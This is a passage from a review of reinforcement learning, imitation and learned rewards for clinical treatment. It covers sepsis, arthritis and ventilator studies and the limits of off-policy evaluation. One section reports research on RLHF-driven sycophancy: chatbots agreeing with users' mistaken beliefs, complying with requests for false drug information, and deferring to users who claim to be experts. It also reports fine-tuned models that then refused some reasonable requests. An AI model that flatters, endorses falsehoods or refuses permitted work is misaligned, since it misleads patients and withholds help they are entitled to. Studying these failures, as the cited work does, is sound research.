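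For comparison, Matsson and colleagues trained four RL policies. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. DQN does the same with a neural network. BCQ and CQL are versions for offline use. BCQ rules out actions that clinicians were unlikely to take, and CQL lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. The table shows the policies' results with weighted importance sampling and the effective sample size, which indicates how many patients each estimate is effectively based on.

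| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, in proportion | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
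| DQN | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| BCQ | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| CQL | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The arthritis result is the study's clearest support for imitation's good reputation. Patients under their own doctors had an average disease score of about 11.1, and the estimate for always giving the most common treatment is 9.3. That estimate rests on the equivalent of 406 of the 779 patients, while the estimates for the RL policies rest on the equivalent of 3 to 7, too few to tell whether those policies would help or harm anyone.

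In sepsis, the policy of choosing the most common treatment has an effective sample size of 64, compared with 2 to 19 for the RL policies, but 64 is still less than 3% of the test patients. The middle half of the estimates for this policy runs from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the clinicians' 71.6. Imitation was harder to evaluate in sepsis than in arthritis because sepsis doctors vary more and decide more often. The effective sample sizes are roughly what one would expect if doctors made the most common choice 55% of the time at each of six decisions in sepsis and 85% at each of four visits in arthritis.

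Allowing only the three most common sepsis treatments gives a much steadier estimate of 75.1, with an effective sample size of 629. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, this means an estimated 87.6% survival, compared with 85.8% in the records. The policy differs from current practice only in that it drops the rarer dose combinations. But if doctors reserved those combinations for patients who were dying in ways the model's 20 variables didn't capture, dropping them would raise the survival estimate without preventing any deaths.

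The advantage over RL almost disappears when Matsson and colleagues use outcomes to choose among the common treatments. Picking whichever of three treatments has the best average outcome cuts the effective sample size to 17 in arthritis and 7 in sepsis, although the trees and the list of permitted treatments stay the same. This suggests that the difficulty comes less from RL as a training method than from how far a policy departs from what clinicians did.

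Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain part of the arthritis result. In most groups, the most common choice is to stay on the current drug, and in one large group fewer than 7% of patients switch. Patients who stay on a drug are often those who respond to it and tolerate it, and the registry may not fully record this. When Matsson and colleagues made switching more likely, the estimated disease scores also mostly improved, but the estimates became much less certain, so we can't tell from these records whether these patients should change drugs more often.

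### Why a random policy scored highest

The random policy has the highest estimated value in the sepsis column, at 97.9. If the figure were right, assigning fluids and vasopressors at random would raise survival from about 86% to 99%. This is clinically implausible, and the estimate came out so high because the effective sample size was only 1.6.

The effective sample is so small that one or two patients determine the estimate for each division of the data. These patients get far more weight than the others because their doctors happened to do something close to what the random policy prescribed. About 86% of all the sepsis patients lived, so the patient with the most weight is usually a survivor and the estimate is close to +100. If that patient died, the estimate drops sharply. Matsson and colleagues call the figures averages, but a quarter of the random policy's estimates were 59.7 or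 lower and none could exceed 100, so 97.9 must be a median, which doesn't reflect the long tail of very low estimates.

A policy can therefore score well in this test because almost no patients were treated the way it recommends. DQN has the highest value of the RL policies, 89.3, and also the smallest effective sample size, 1.7. CQL doesn't fit the pattern, with a value of 67.3 and an effective sample size of 6.5, but at these sizes any score is possible. The random policy had the highest estimate in this study. A developer who trained many policies and kept the one with the highest estimate would tend to pick one that too few records match to test.

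The RL policies might still be good. The table shows only that importance sampling, the one family of methods that Matsson and colleagues used, can't determine from these records whether the policies are good.

### Filling in outcomes that the records lack

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built ICU-Sepsis, a patient simulator based on MIMIC-III, so that researchers could compare RL methods on the same problem. The second version has 713 patient states and the usual 25 actions, which makes 17,825 state-action combinations. For each combination, the simulator needs the probability of every possible next state. Only 2,238 combinations, about 13%, have more than 20 examples in the records, so the developers had to fill in the rest by a rule.

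Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, showed how much a policy's score can depend on the simulator's rule for rarely used actions. By default, the simulator gives such an action the average effect of the well-recorded actions in the same state. Under an alternative rule in the same software, a rarely used action kills the patient. A policy's score is the share of simulated patients who survive. A random policy scores 0.780 under the averaging rule, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782, but only 0.008 under the alternative rule.

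A random policy takes at least one rarely used action in 98.9% of simulated stays. The averaging rule replaces each of these actions with a blend of what doctors commonly did, so random treatment looks like ordinary care. Under the death rule, nearly all simulated patients die. Neither score depends on what happened to real patients who received the rare treatments.

The clinicians' own score also falls, from 0.782 to 0.416, because they took a rarely used action in 47.6% of stays. The score of an imitation model that reproduced the full range of their choices would fall too, but a model that kept to well-recorded actions would avoid this however it was trained. A version of BCQ with this restriction scores 0.803 under both rules. On this simulator, the value of an RL policy that keeps to common actions is more certain than the value of a perfect copy of the clinicians.

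Alif and colleagues use the two rules to put limits on a policy's value. No outcome is worse than death, so the death rule gives the lowest value the policy could have. The averaging rule gives the highest, as long as rare actions are no better than the average of the common ones, an assumption they call "no hidden benefit". They certify one policy as better than another if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest.

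They applied this test to 50 policies from 20 learning methods, with 50 sets of simulated training data. In comparisons where at least one policy sometimes took a rare action, they could certify a winner 46.3% of the time under the assumption and 6.6% without it. The share falls from 46.3% to 24.9% if rare actions could have even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. For one version of BCQ, a benefit of that size would add at most 0.4 percentage points to survival.

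The assumption may well be false where RL would be most useful. A treatment that doctors seldom use but should use more has the kind of hidden benefit that the assumption excludes. Without the assumption, Alif and colleagues could not certify that any policy beats the clinicians, or even that any policy beats the random one.

The certificates also assume that the estimated effects for the well-recorded 13% are correct. Alif and colleagues tested this assumption on a different sepsis simulator, for which they knew the true effect of every action. When they used the true effects for the common actions, all 152,237 certified comparisons were right. When they estimated those effects from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, as a real developer would have to, 10.6% of the certified comparisons were wrong. Most of the errors were in comparisons between policies that never took a rare action,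 so a policy that stays close to the records is easier to evaluate but still subject to estimation error.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In one experiment, Alif and colleagues hid from the evaluation whether each simulated patient had diabetes, and the share of certified comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. This is an example of unmeasured confounding, which no rule for filling in rare actions corrects.

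### RL that stays close to the records

RL researchers have responded to such criticism mainly by keeping their policies close to the recorded treatments. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) compared CQL with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on diabetes and sepsis records. They report that CQL's recommendations were closer to clinical practice and had better estimated outcomes. But staying close to recorded treatments, like imitation, can preserve doctors' bad habits. Nambiar and colleagues therefore trained CQL on data in which rare actions appeared more often than in the records, and report a further improvement.

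Restrained training does not guarantee a policy that can be evaluated from the records. BCQ and CQL both use it, but neither reached an effective sample size of 20 in Matsson and colleagues' study. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) went beyond restrained training with a procedure called PROP-RL. They studied loop diuretics, drugs that make the body pass excess fluid, in patients who arrived at a Michigan hospital's emergency department and needed oxygen. The only decision each day was whether to give one. The reward was +100 if the patient left hospital alive or survived the first eight days, and −100 for death.

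PROP-RL sorts patients into states with a neural network and a clustering step, then learns a policy using BCQ and a second constraint that discourages poorly recorded actions. In states where neither choice seems to affect the outcome much, it leaves the decision to the clinician. Lee and colleagues repeated the training on ten splits of the data and excluded any policy whose effective sample size was below 10% of the number of validation patients.

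The final policy covers 60 states. It defers to the clinician in 36, recommends what most clinicians did in 22, and goes against the majority in only 2. Lee and colleagues trained it on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. Its effective sample size on the test set was 3,168, or 47%. By this measure, the records support the policy far better than Matsson and colleagues' sepsis data support always giving the most common treatment. The effective sample size for that approach was under 3%, which would have failed the 10% minimum.

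Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7% across the test set. The 95% confidence interval runs from a very slight increase in deaths to a drop of 1.05 percentage points, so the data are just compatible with no benefit. Lee and colleagues report a P value of 0.03, but from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the policy is better. The policy did better in 96.7% of their resampled datasets.

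The result looks stronger among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two states where the policy goes against the majority. Estimated mortality among these stays fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points for the reduction. That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 fewer across the whole test set, so nearly all the estimated benefit seems to come from two of the 60 states.

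Patients in those states were somewhat older than average, with mild kidney impairment and blood tests that suggested excess fluid. Clinicians gave about a third of them a diuretic, and the policy would give it to all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that clinicians hesitated because they were worried about the kidneys, and that more patients might have benefited from the drug. Clinicians may also have used signs that were not recorded to pick out the patients who could best tolerate the drug, and those patients might have done better even without it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may remain and describe their study as a first step before testing the policy on new patients.

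Without the step that defers to clinicians, no policy reached the 10% minimum. This RL policy was testable because it mostly deferred to clinicians or agreed with the majority of them. A clinician can also read it as a list of 60 recommendations, though the neural network that assigns a patient to one of the 60 states is much harder to explain.

### Simulated patients with known outcomes

Hargrave and colleagues built EpiCare partly to find out how far an off-policy estimate can be from a policy's true performance. EpiCare simulates invented diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and 8 symptoms, and a patient receives up to eight courses of treatment. The highest score is 100, for a patient who recovers quickly and cheaply. Symptoms, treatment costs and serious adverse events lower the score.

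For each of eight diseases, they simulated 131,072 patients in a clinical trial that assigned treatments partly at random. Random assignment removes confounding, so the conditions were far better than in hospital records. They trained several models on these patients, estimated each model's score from another 131,072 patients, and then measured its true score by having it treat new simulated patients. They also trained the models on data from a simulated clinician who follows standard care and can't see the hidden state. The table gives the typical error of weighted importance sampling across the eight diseases, and true scores for one of them. TD3+BC is an RL method that includes an imitation term.

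| Model | Typical error of the estimate | True score, trained on trial data | True score, trained on standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.3 | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| CQL | 10.7 | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| DQN | 10.9 | 77.0 | −59.6 |
| IQL (another restrained RL method) | 35.0 | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| TD3+BC | 36.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 |

Behaviour cloning was by far the easiest model to evaluate, as its reputation suggests, but it performed worst of the models in the table when trained on trial data. An error of about 11 points in estimating CQL's score would not hide its 55-point lead over behaviour cloning, so in this case a rough estimate for CQL would have been more useful than a precise one for behaviour cloning. Other evaluation methods had much larger errors. A direct method, which predicts outcomes with a fitted model, missed CQL's true score by 106 points on average.

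Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a separate comparison on the same eight diseases. Behaviour cloning averaged 15.7, standard care 29.9 and CQL 54.4. Two other RL methods, EDAC and AWAC, did worse than behaviour cloning, so using rewards did not always improve results.

These averages put imitation at a disadvantage, because a model that copies a partly random trial also copies its random choices. Hospital records are more like the standard-care data, where the gap is much smaller, with CQL scoring 54.3 and behaviour cloning 41.5. DQN, which has no protection against overrating actions it has rarely seen, fell to −59.6. The simulated clinician tried fewer treatments than were used in the trial, which made the data better to copy but left RL with less to learn from.

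RL also needed data from many patients. When Shin and colleagues trained CQL on 1,024 patients, its average fell to 15.8, well below standard care. Hargrave and colleagues found that, as they added data, DQN was the first method to beat standard care, at 2,048 patients. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than choosing treatments at random. The largest real trial of this design had 2,876 patients.

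## Studies that learn the reward from clinicians

A reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital needing permanent dialysis. Clinicians care about the difference, but few could say how many points it is worth. Some researchers therefore estimate the reward from what clinicians did or wrote.

A minority of studies learn the reward from clinicians. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a review of work in intensive care, covers six papers on treatment decisions, two of which used inverse RL. All six used American records, and five used versions of MIMIC, the Boston database used in most of the sepsis research.

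### Inferring a reward from treatment records

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied inverse RL to decisions about when to take a patient off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give. Keeping a patient on the ventilator too long raises costs, and removing it too early can cause complications.

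With guidance from clinicians, Yu and colleagues wrote the reward's seven terms, which cover stable vital signs, sharp changes in those signs, coming off the ventilator, staying off it, coming off before meeting the oxygen criteria, staying on it, and going back on it. The algorithm estimated only the terms' weights, which add up to 1.

It starts with a guess at the weights and uses ordinary RL to find the best policy for them. It then calculates how probable the clinicians' decisions would be if they were roughly following that policy:

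P(a|s) = e^(αQ(s,a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s,b))

where Q(s,a) is the long-run reward expected from action a in state s, the sum runs over every available action b, and α sets how consistently clinicians choose the better option. If two doses differ by 1 point in long-run reward, a clinician picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly and repeats the calculation, favouring weights that make the recorded decisions more probable.

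Yu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which did not converge. They thought this was because a patient's length of stay and number of intubations depend on bed shortages and doctors' personal habits as well as on the goals of treatment. Inverse RL has no direct way to separate clinicians' goals from constraints such as bed shortages.

They trained the second method on 566 hospital admissions and tested it on another 141. The resulting policy agreed with clinicians on 99.7% of ventilator decisions and 54.2% of propofol doses. A rule that always kept a patient's current ventilator status could match the ventilator figure. The records have a decision every ten minutes, or about 1,065 per admission in the test set, so if patients went on or off the ventilator one to three times each, that rule would agree with clinicians about 99.7% to 99.9% of the time.

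The policy also agreed with clinicians more often in cases that had gone badly. Yu and colleagues treated admissions with a single intubation and a successful breathing test as expert care, and the policy matched 44.5% of propofol doses in those admissions. It matched 63.4% in admissions with repeat intubations, which they attributed to wrong decisions. They suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. The study provides little support for treating the inferred reward as a record of what good clinicians value.

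### Adding measurements that predict death

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined inverse RL with a "mini-tree" that selects the measurements most closely related to death. From the records of 14,012 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, it selected blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. Yu and Huang used these alongside four measures from sepsis guidelines: two organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Their algorithm then adjusted each measure's weight in the reward while a neural network learned hourly doses of fluids and vasopressors. The reward therefore comes partly from clinicians' decisions, partly from guidelines and partly from which patients died.

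Yu and Huang tried seven combinations of these measures. The best, which used blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and clotting time, gave an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. Using all six measures gave 12.2%, and using only blood pressure and lactate gave 17.2%. The choice of measures, which people made before inverse RL began, therefore mattered at least as much as the learning. Reporting the best of seven also makes the result look better than it would on new patients.

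Yu and Huang estimated mortality indirectly. They estimated the long-run reward of clinicians' recorded decisions, grouped the decisions by that estimate, and calculated the share of patients in each group who died. They then estimated the new policy's long-run reward and used the death rate that corresponded to it. But patients in the high-reward groups may have survived because they were less ill to begin with, so a policy with a high estimated reward will not necessarily give sicker patients the same chance of survival.

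### Learning from poor decisions

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked clinicians' decisions before learning from them, so their method doesn't have to assume that all the decisions were good. They worked with clinical experts to write rules that flag a decision as poor if the patient soon gets worse. Their more careful rule for sepsis gives one point each for a rise in the organ-failure score, a rise in lactate to above 2, and a fall in mean blood pressure to below 65, and flags the decision if the total is above the average for similar patients.

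They trained one model to imitate the flagged decisions and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the flagged ones. They mixed the two models' choices equally to make a third policy of middling quality. They then ran all three on the records of other patients and trained a neural network to give the highest total reward to the good policy's choices, less to the mixed policy's, and least to the poor policy's. Finally, an RL algorithm learned a new policy from that reward.

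This procedure uses imitation to produce a reward and then uses RL to go beyond the imitation. However, the ranking comes from a rule that people wrote, so any mistakes in the rule carry over to the learned reward. If a patient was going to deteriorate whatever the doctor did, the rule may still count the deterioration against the doctor's last decision. The comparison sequences also keep the recorded patient states and change only the treatments, so the reward network is never trained on how a patient would have responded to a different choice.

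Perera and colleagues compared Smart Imitator with several RL and imitation methods, using records of 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes from a hospital in Singapore. Their abstract gives larger numbers, which count treatment sequences. For sepsis, they report the average reward, estimated by a form of importance sampling, and an effective sample size that counts treatment steps instead of patients.

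| Sepsis policy | Estimated reward | Effective sample size (steps) | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.36% |
| ACIL (imitation) | 0.83 | 545 | 17.29% |
| IC-GAIL (imitation) | 7.44 | 251 | 18.25% |
| NFQ (RL) | 12.80 | 80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN (RL) | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.76% |
| Smart Imitator | 20.40 | 860 | 11.87% |

Smart Imitator's estimated mortality is based on only 2.3% of the available steps. It implies that changing the doses of two treatments would prevent more than four in ten deaths, which would be a remarkably large effect. The table's two measures of success, reward and estimated mortality, also conflict for D3QN, which earns much less reward than the clinicians but has an estimated mortality nearly a third lower. At least one of these measures must therefore be a poor guide to how patients would fare.

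In diabetes, the outcome was the share of patients whose HbA1c ended at 7% or above, estimated at 58.2% for Smart Imitator and 73.6% for clinicians. The best RL baseline and POfD, a method that mixes imitation with RL, were both about 66.4%. The study didn't include plain behaviour cloning or a policy of always giving the most common treatment as baselines, so its results don't establish whether the learned reward beats the simple models that Matsson and colleagues found easiest to evaluate.

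The learned rewards also lead to conflicting advice. Yu and Huang's policies recommended about 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave, while Smart Imitator recommended more. Both studies used sepsis records from the same Boston hospital, but the records covered overlapping rather than identical periods and were prepared differently. Perera and colleagues cite trials that support giving more vasopressor, but the disagreement shows how much the result can depend on the way researchers build the reward.

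### Learning from what clinicians write

Researchers can also learn a reward from judgements about patients' care instead of from treatment decisions. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues used a large language model to score hospital stays from the discharge summaries that doctors write at the end of each stay. Scores ranged from 1, for a sudden death that might have been avoidable, to 5, for survival with good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores matched theirs about as closely as their scores matched each other's (0.910 against 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

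Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay the higher total reward. The network's estimate of the chance that stay i is better than stay j is

P(i better than j) = e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(Rᵢ) + e^(Rⱼ))

where R is the sum of the rewards for every four-hour period of the stay. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training raises or lowers the rewards until these chances fit the pairs, with more weight on pairs whose scores are far apart. Researchers use the same basic formula to train language models on people's ratings.

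The data covered 25,370 intensive care stays. The learned reward had a correlation of −0.57 with death and 0.48 with days free of organ support. A reward based only on survival correlated more strongly with death (−0.64) but less strongly with support-free days (0.38). Some of this agreement comes from the scoring method, because the language model gave every death a 1 or 2 and every survival at least a 3, and its instructions included how to interpret a patient's discharge destination. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward, the correlations almost vanished.

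Each pair compares different patients, not different treatments for the same patient. Patients who arrive with a mild infection tend to receive little treatment and recover well, so the network may learn to reward light treatment even though they recovered well because the infection was mild. The network's 48 variables allow it to adjust for this only partly.

Before training the policy, Tan and colleagues also compressed the reward for each period into a range from −1 to 1. This preserves the ranking of individual periods but can reverse the ranking of whole stays. For example, a stay with rewards of 3 and 0 has a total of 3, which is higher than the 2.8 for a stay with rewards of 1.4 and 1.4. Under the simplest version of their formula, the totals become about 1.0 for the first stay and 1.8 for the second. The policy can therefore be trained on a reward that ranks patients differently from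 the summaries.

The usual off-policy estimate of a policy's performance is in units of the reward, so estimates for policies trained on different rewards are not directly comparable. Tan and colleagues instead measured how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's advice and whether a larger distance was associated with worse outcomes. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer support-free days in the first week and about 62% higher odds of death. As with the AI Clinician, however, this association could arise even if the policy's advice were useless, because sicker patients tend to receive more treatment and to die more often. Adjusting for age and severity at the start of care removes only part of this effect.

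The table sets out the checks in the four studies.

| Study | Clinical sense of the reward | Link to outcomes | Another hospital | Test on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Researchers interpreted seven weights | Agreement with clinicians only | No | No |
| Yu and Huang | Named measures, but no printed weights | Estimated mortality | No | No |
| Perera and colleagues | Experts helped write the ranking rules | Higher average reward for survivors | No | No |
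| Tan and colleagues | Clinicians checked the scores used for training | Correlations with death and recovery | Reward only | No |

To test the reward at another hospital, Tan and colleagues trained a version of it on the variables that both databases held and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where it still tracked outcomes. They retrained the policies on the Amsterdam records, so they did not test whether a policy trained on the Boston records would work in Amsterdam. The insulin system RL-DITR has been used on patients, but its reward was written by people rather than learned.

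A hospital could keep collecting clinicians' judgements after the system is released. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a design that treats each override of a recommendation as a new comparison, with the clinician's choice ranked above the system's. Decisions by more capable clinicians count for more, and the reward is re-estimated every month. The reward can also depend on who pays for the patient's care and on the terms of the contract, so reviewers would have to check whether the system had learned what helps patients or what suits the payer. They would have to repeat this check as the reward changed.

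### Language models that learn from ratings

The learned rewards that affect the most people's health are probably those used to train general-purpose chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate text, then ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second network, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. RL then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

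The people who compare the answers may prefer one that agrees with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn such a preference into sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. RLHF usually maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With ideal training, the new chance of each answer is proportional to

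(chance under the starting model) × e^(β × reward)

where a larger β means stronger pressure to raise the reward. Suppose the starting model endorses a patient's mistaken belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the reward model scores endorsement 1 point higher. Endorsement rises to about 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, the same reward has little effect until β is large.

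To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that the learned reward can cause a model to agree with users' mistakes, although the questions were about general knowledge, not medicine. It also shows that optimisation helps when the reward favours correcting the mistake.

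OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such lapses to training that gives too much weight to users' short-term preferences.

Medical studies find the same behaviour but do not isolate its cause. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for false information about 50 drugs with both brand and generic names. A typical request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Three GPT models complied every time, even though earlier tests had shown they could match the brand and generic names. Telling the models they could refuse, and reminding them to recall the facts first, raised the refusal rate of GPT-4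 and GPT-4o to 94%.

Chen and colleagues then used supervised learning to train two smaller models on 300 examples of such requests with suitable refusals. The training also worked on drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o mini went from refusing 12% of false requests about cancer drugs to refusing all of them. But one of the retrained models also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests, and the other refused 8. The study shows that imitating good answers can correct sycophancy, but not that a model trained only by imitation would have avoided it.

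Later models had the same problem. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, gave models multiple-choice questions from medical exams and added a wrong suggestion from the user. When the user also claimed to be a medical expert, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1 but only 1.6 points for GPT-OSS-120b. Most of the models did much better when the claim of expertise was in the background instructions instead of the user's message. A developer who tests only one phrasing of the question could easily miss the problem.

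For some patients, a chatbot's agreement is harmful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A therapist would help the patient discover that the fear is unfounded, while an agreeable chatbot may list unlikely ways the infection could happen and then offer comfort. The patient might well rate that answer highly, so collecting more ratings from such patients could make the reward worse.

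### A learned reward as an explanation

Supporters of inverse RL can argue that it makes a system easier to explain, because the reward shows what clinicians seem to value. A reviewer who sees a reward with seven named terms can object to it before anyone trains a policy. Yu and colleagues make this kind of argument for their ventilator study. If every term mattered equally, each weight would be about 0.14, but the algorithm gave 0.26 to keeping vital signs in a normal range and 0.28 to time on the ventilator. They concluded that doctors prioritize both.

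But many rewards can fit the same decisions. In this study, a policy trained with seven equal weights agreed with clinicians on 53.5% of combined decisions, compared with 53.9% for one trained with the learned weights. It is therefore barely possible to tell from the records whether a doctor gives time on the ventilator 14 times as much weight as going back on it or gives the two equal weight. Some rewards can be ruled out, since three sets of random weights led to agreement of only 14% to 24%.

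Even the direction of the largest weight, 0.28, is unclear. It could mean that doctors want patients off the ventilator or that they tend to leave them on it. Yu and colleagues describe it as a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but the term has a plus sign in their printed formula, which would reward keeping the patient on it. The results seem to fit the formula better. In both sets of weights that matched clinicians well, staying on the ventilator had at least as much weight as staying off, while in the three that matched badly it had less.

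Yu and Huang's sepsis reward has a similar problem. They define the lactate term as the new reading minus the old one, so a positive weight would reward a rise in lactate, which is usually a bad sign. Without seeing the learned weights, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm made that weight negative.

Rewards learned from comparisons are also ambiguous, because preferences identify a reward only through differences in total score (*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). For a chatbot, adding 10 points to every possible answer to one question does not change how those answers rank. This does no harm in use, but it means that a score of 12 on one patient's question and 2 on another's does not show that the first patient got better advice.

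Smart Imitator and the system built by Tan and colleagues both use neural networks for the reward, so the reward itself needs explaining. Tan and colleagues plotted how their reward changed with the doses of fluid and vasopressor. It penalised heavy treatment in less severely ill patients and favoured moderate treatment in the sickest. Clinicians can check whether this pattern looks sensible, which could expose a badly wrong reward. But the plots cannot show whether the pattern reflects good care or the fact that patients with milder illness need less treatment.

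Inverse RL also assumes that clinicians' behaviour reflects a coherent reward, as *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* points out. If half the doctors on a ward prioritise early removal of the ventilator and the other half prioritise stable vital signs, the algorithm may learn a compromise that none of them holds. A better test of whether a reward learned on one ward explains the doctors' behaviour would be to see if it predicts what they do when beds, staffing or drugs change.

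Even a readable reward would not show how the system gets from its aim to a dose. In the ventilator study, a doctor who accepted all seven weights would still have to follow a calculation that adds up the results of 100 small decision trees to find out why the system had recommended a particular dose of propofol.

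## Experiments on clinicians: what they want explained, and whether explanations help

Much of the case for simple models depends on the expectation that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will be better able to reject it when those reasons are bad. Researchers have tested this expectation by asking clinicians what they want explained and by measuring how they use explanations, and the two kinds of evidence often disagree.

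### What clinicians ask for

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of what clinicians want from a treatment recommender in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients, then interviewed them. The treatment recommendations came from a retrained version of the AI Clinician, the RL system for sepsis.

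Several participants said they would decide whether to trust such a system before using it, by reading how its developers had built and tested it. The most common suggestion was a randomised trial, while others would accept evidence that patients did better when clinicians followed the advice. One senior physician said the system could run without waking anyone up if it made the same decisions as that physician 95% of the time, which is in effect a test of imitation. But the same physician was "highly suspect of what other people do". A model trained on a hospital's records copies those other people, so a clinician who likes the idea of imitation may still not want the model that a developer can build.

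Eight of the 24 expected the system to follow the sepsis guidelines, which call for fluids first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. Eleven said they would next examine the patient at the bedside, for example by ultrasound, and participants trusted such checks more than any data the system had. Bedside findings are often missing from the records too, so the clinicians had noticed the same gap that causes unmeasured confounding when developers evaluate a policy.

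In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors similar questions after an experiment with the original AI Clinician. On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctors rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.33 and of observational evidence at 3.01. They rated the usefulness of the explanations they had just seen at only about 2 out of 5.

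Developers may also misjudge which explanations clinicians need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that expected to need technical methods such as SHAP. The clinicians did not ask for detailed explanations, and several said they felt personally responsible for whether the predictions were right. The team settled on a graph of the model's prediction for each five-second window, which clinicians could compare with their own assessment. This fits the claim in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) that engineers want to understand a model's inner workings, while clinicians care more about whether its output makes clinical sense.

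### Rudin, Ghassemi and London

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood test results.

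Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, but their remedy is rigorous validation. In 2021 they argued that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual patients. A heat map can show that a model relied on one area of a chest X-ray, but not whether it picked up a sign of infection there or some quirk of the image. Clinicians tend to assume the model looked for whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues see explanations mainly as a way for developers to find faults.

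The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They use both drugs because studies show that the drugs work, whereas plausible theories about the body have often proved wrong. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports a related argument that a system's usability and performance matter more than its explainability, as long as its outputs are accurate and validated.

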